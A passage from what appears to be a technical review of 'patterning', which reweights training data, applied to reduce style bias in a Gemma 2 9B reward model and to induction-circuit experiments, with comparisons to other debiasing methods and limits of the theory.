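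The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about nine billion weights, on 74,508 pairs of answers from the public Skywork dataset. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and the rejected answer. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into the model's probability that the chosen answer is preferred. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31.

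They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each right and wrong answer in three styles, from short to long with formatting. The right answer has the richer style in the Easy comparisons, the styles match in the Normal ones, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the Hard ones. The ordinary reward model was right in 87.6% of the Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of the Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

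The three observables were the model's losses on these three sets of comparisons. The target was (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. Training pair j then received the weight

ρ_j = 1 + α (A⁺dμ)_j

with α = 250. If the last factor was 0.002, for example, the weight was 1.5. About 5% of the weights came out negative. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers and used the size of the weight. A second target had 15 observables, one for each difficulty level in chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs:

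| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Same, with one group of pairs restored | 76.7 | 70.7 | 57.0 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

With the first target, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard fell from about 45 points to 17, a substantial reduction in bias. But accuracy rose 14.2 points on Hard and fell by almost as much on Easy, and it hardly changed when the styles matched, so the model relied less on style without becoming better at judging content. The gains on Hard also varied by subject. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on chat questions but stayed at about 29% on coding questions.

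The worst side effect was on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where a helpful reply is correct and a refusal is wrong. Accuracy on the Easy version fell by 44.1 points. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal in favour of an answer at least twice as long. The method had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27 and swapped the labels of more than a quarter of them. Restoring their weight to 1 and retraining cut the drop to 13.3 points and preserved the gain on Hard. This well-controlled experiment on the data shows one practical advantage of the method, which is that people can inspect and correct the weights because each belongs to a particular example.

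### Comparison with simpler ways to remove the bias

The weights measure more than length, since their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23 for the first target and almost zero for the second. To test length alone, the researchers made the weights depend only on the difference in word count. For each standard deviation increase in this difference, the weight fell by about 4.4 times the standard deviation of the first target's weights. Pairs more than one standard deviation from the average difference kept a weight of 1. In a single run, accuracy fell to 46.3% on Easy and rose to 72.0% on Hard. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, the model lost 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for patterning in the same run. The length rule was therefore far too strong at this setting, and the researchers acknowledge that a weaker version might work better. The test doesn't show that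 patterning beats a well-tuned length rule.

SteerRM, a method from another group, suppresses sparse autoencoder features related to formatting while the reward model runs. Its best gain on Hard was 10.3 points, or 13.2 when its features came from RM-Bench examples. SteerRM was tested on other reward models, so the difference from the 14.2-point gain is hard to interpret. It needs no retraining, whereas measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs. Better data can lead to much higher scores than either method. A model of similar size from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers curated 26 million preference pairs, scored 97.0% on Easy and 86.5% on Hard.

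A comparison with GradSim would also be useful. GradSim needs no sampling and gives much the same pattern as the covariances when the pull towards the trained weights is strong. The pull was very strong in this study (γ = 50,000, with nβ = 300). If GradSim led to similar weights, most of the 2,000 hours would be unnecessary.

The benchmark comparison is also somewhat biased towards patterning, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and its strength. Style bias is also an unusually convenient fault to correct, since a benchmark can vary an answer's style while keeping its content the same. The researchers expect flattery or cheating for reward to be harder to separate from real quality.

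The weights also worked for other models without new measurements. On Hard, they raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B by 16.0 points and Gemma 2 27B by 13.6, but Llama 3.1 8B by only 2.8. Reusing weights could greatly reduce the computation needed for patterning within a family of models. The results also suggest that the weights reflect how such models learn from these pairs more than they reflect one network's internal arrangement.

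### Changes outside the linear range

The derivation of patterning assumes an infinitesimal change in the data, but all of these experiments made large changes. In the induction experiment, the weight of some tokens fell to zero and the weight of others quadrupled. In the bracket experiment, "almost nested" sequences rose from about 0.5% of the incorrect examples to more than a third.

For the reward model, the predicted shift in the losses is αβ times the target. With nβ = 300 and n = 74,508, β is about 0.004 and αβ is about 1, so the loss on Hard should fall by about 2. A loss can't be negative, so this is possible only if the loss on Hard starts above 2. The researchers say the prescribed shifts are about as large as the losses. They conclude that the theory gives a direction, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding.

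Swapping the labels adds another departure from the theory. If the model already scores the chosen answer f points above the rejected one, the swap makes the training signal e^f times as strong as it would be with the negative weight, or more than seven times as strong when f is 2. This factor grows with the score difference, so a few pairs that the model already ranks with high confidence could have a large effect.

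In the induction experiment, PC2's share of the variance tripled between a = 0 and a = 1, then levelled off and fell slightly at a = 4, although the induction heads were stronger. Each share comes from a single network, so the small differences may be noise, but they give no evidence that the response is proportional to the change in the data. A sweep of much smaller changes, with many networks retrained at each size, would show where proportionality ends. The experiments so far support the predicted signs but not the predicted sizes.

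### Directions measured at the end of training

Wang and Murfet measured PC2 in a finished network but applied the resulting data weights from the first step of training, when the network had no induction circuit and the tokens had not yet separated along PC2. The theory doesn't guarantee that a direction measured at w* is already helpful that early. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, extra weight on induction tokens during an early window of training delayed the induction heads.

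This seems to conflict with *Patterning*, where quadrupling the weight from the start of training sped up the heads' development. The two results are compatible if reweighting helps more in the later steps than it hurts in the early ones, since constant weighting includes both. Returning to normal weights after an early window may also be disruptive in itself. Starting the reweighting at different steps and keeping it on until the end would help distinguish these explanations.

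The success of the constant weighting doesn't show that PC2 had the same meaning throughout training. For the weighting to work, the training data only needed to contain more of the tokens that an induction circuit eventually helps to predict. The assumption that PC2's meaning stayed the same is easier to accept for the reward model, because its training started from a capable language model and went through the preference data only once.

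Wang and Murfet plan to measure the responses repeatedly and adjust the data as training proceeds. This would remove the need for the assumption but multiply the computation required. To reduce this, they suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities, or intervening only in short critical periods.

### What retraining can establish about modules

Researchers changed the training data in a direction identified from the susceptibilities, and the networks trained on the new data changed in the intended direction. Because retraining is an intervention, this evidence is more than correlational, and it makes it very unlikely that the measured directions are only artefacts of the sampler.

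However, the intervention acts on the data and not directly on a module, which is a group of components. A network in which all the heads shared the work of copying would also learn to copy sooner if repeated sequences had more weight, so this result doesn't show that a module does the copying. The later two experiments give no information about components, because their observables describe the whole network. Their responses distinguished two algorithms and three kinds of comparison but did not locate any of them in particular heads.

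Only the induction experiment includes evidence about separate parts. Previous-token heads in layer 0 and induction heads in layer 1 strengthened and weakened together. One would expect this if they formed a unit, but also if they were unrelated mechanisms that both improved the prediction of repeated sequences. The reported results don't show whether the current-token head, whose membership of the circuit is disputed, changed in the same way. Calculating the current-token attention score for the 16 retrained networks could settle this, and it is as easy to calculate as the other two scores.

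To test whether a proposed group of heads is separate from the rest, researchers would need to predict what stays the same. They could choose a target that changes the component losses of that group but not those of any other head, retrain many networks, and compare the changes head by head. Heads with the same function appear in different positions when the random seed changes, so the researchers would have to start the new networks from the same initial weights or first match the heads by function. They could then disable the group in each network and check that performance worsened only on the data patterns they had reweighted.
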